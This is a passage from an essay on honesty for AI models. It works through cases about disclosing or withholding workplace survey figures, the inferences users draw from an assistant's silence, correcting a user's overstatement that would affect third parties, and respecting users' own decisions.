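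Carl may go quiet when he learns that he is in the minority, which would be a loss to his colleagues as well as to him. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that an unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the majority has missed. For example, Carl might know that a customer in another time zone depends on the evening replies.

If Carl asks how many colleagues support the rule, the assistant has to tell him that 30 do. Saying "many people agree with you" instead would be a white lie, which OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid. The assistant can truthfully add that 30 people is a substantial group and that the result doesn't show they are wrong.

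Honesty is less decisive if he hasn't asked. If he only wants help writing a message in favour of the rule, and nothing in it depends on how many people agree with him, the assistant wouldn't deceive him by not mentioning the survey. It might seem kind to go further and, as a general policy, volunteer the figure to people like Ana and withhold it from people like Carl.

But that policy would stop protecting Carl once users understood it. Take a user who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that most colleagues agree with him. The assistant has a relevant survey 80 per cent of the time, and volunteers it only when the news is good. If it says nothing, the chance that most colleagues agree with him is

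(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17, or 17 per cent.

He could therefore learn almost as much from the assistant's silence as from the survey. The silence would also mislead a user whose colleagues did agree with him but whose company had never run a survey. An assistant that corrects Ana should be just as ready to correct Carl when he makes the same kind of mistake, for example by planning to tell the director that two thirds of the staff support him. When his plans don't depend on the number, it can leave the survey out, as it should for an opponent in the same position. Correcting people will sometimes discourage those who really are in the minority, as the boomerang effect suggests, and no honest wording can rule that out.

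**Dina** is in the majority but overestimates its size. She asks the assistant to correct the grammar of a petition that begins "Nobody here wants to answer messages at night". Her mistake does her little harm, since most of her colleagues do agree with her. It could do more harm to the 30 supporters of answering messages at night, because they would read in a public petition that nobody holds their view.

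OpenAI's 2025 honesty rule applied to third parties as well as users, and the false statement here would reach up to 99 third parties. The assistant should point out the survey and suggest "Most of us don't want to answer messages at night". The change takes a few words and makes the petition harder to dismiss.

If Dina prefers her own version, honesty alone doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because readers might take "nobody" as ordinary exaggeration and the petition is hers. In 2025, OpenAI advised raising a concern briefly and then respecting the user's decision. That advice seems right for a loose phrase in a petition. It would be harder to defend if she wanted to write that the survey had found 100 per cent opposition, because her readers would take that literally.

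The correct national figure would encourage Rosa, but it could lead her to speak up when she would otherwise have sensibly stayed quiet. Suppose she is thinking of telling one colleague what she believes, and would gain 1 point if the colleague agreed and lose 1 if not. If she assumes the national figure of 59% agreement applies to her office, telling the colleague looks worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18. But only a fifth of her office agrees with her, so the expected value is actually 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60.

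If she could lose a promotion by speaking, she might count a hostile response as a loss of 4 points. In general, speaking is worthwhile only if the chance of agreement exceeds c / (b + c), where b is the gain from a friendly response and c is the loss from a hostile one. With b = 1 and c = 4, she would need a chance above 80 per cent, so even the national figure would not justify speaking.

The assistant doesn't know Rosa's colleagues' views, so it can't warn her about them. It can tell her that the poll covers American voters, not her office. It can also ask what she has heard at work and what could happen if people there disagreed. The risks of disagreement at work are as relevant to her decision as the poll.

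Rosa asked for the national figure and the decision is hers, so the assistant shouldn't withhold it for her own protection. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest", and to treat them as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. The assistant might suggest that Rosa first sound out one colleague she trusts. She would learn something about her own office that she can't learn from a national poll, and if the colleague agrees with her, both of them will know that they agree.
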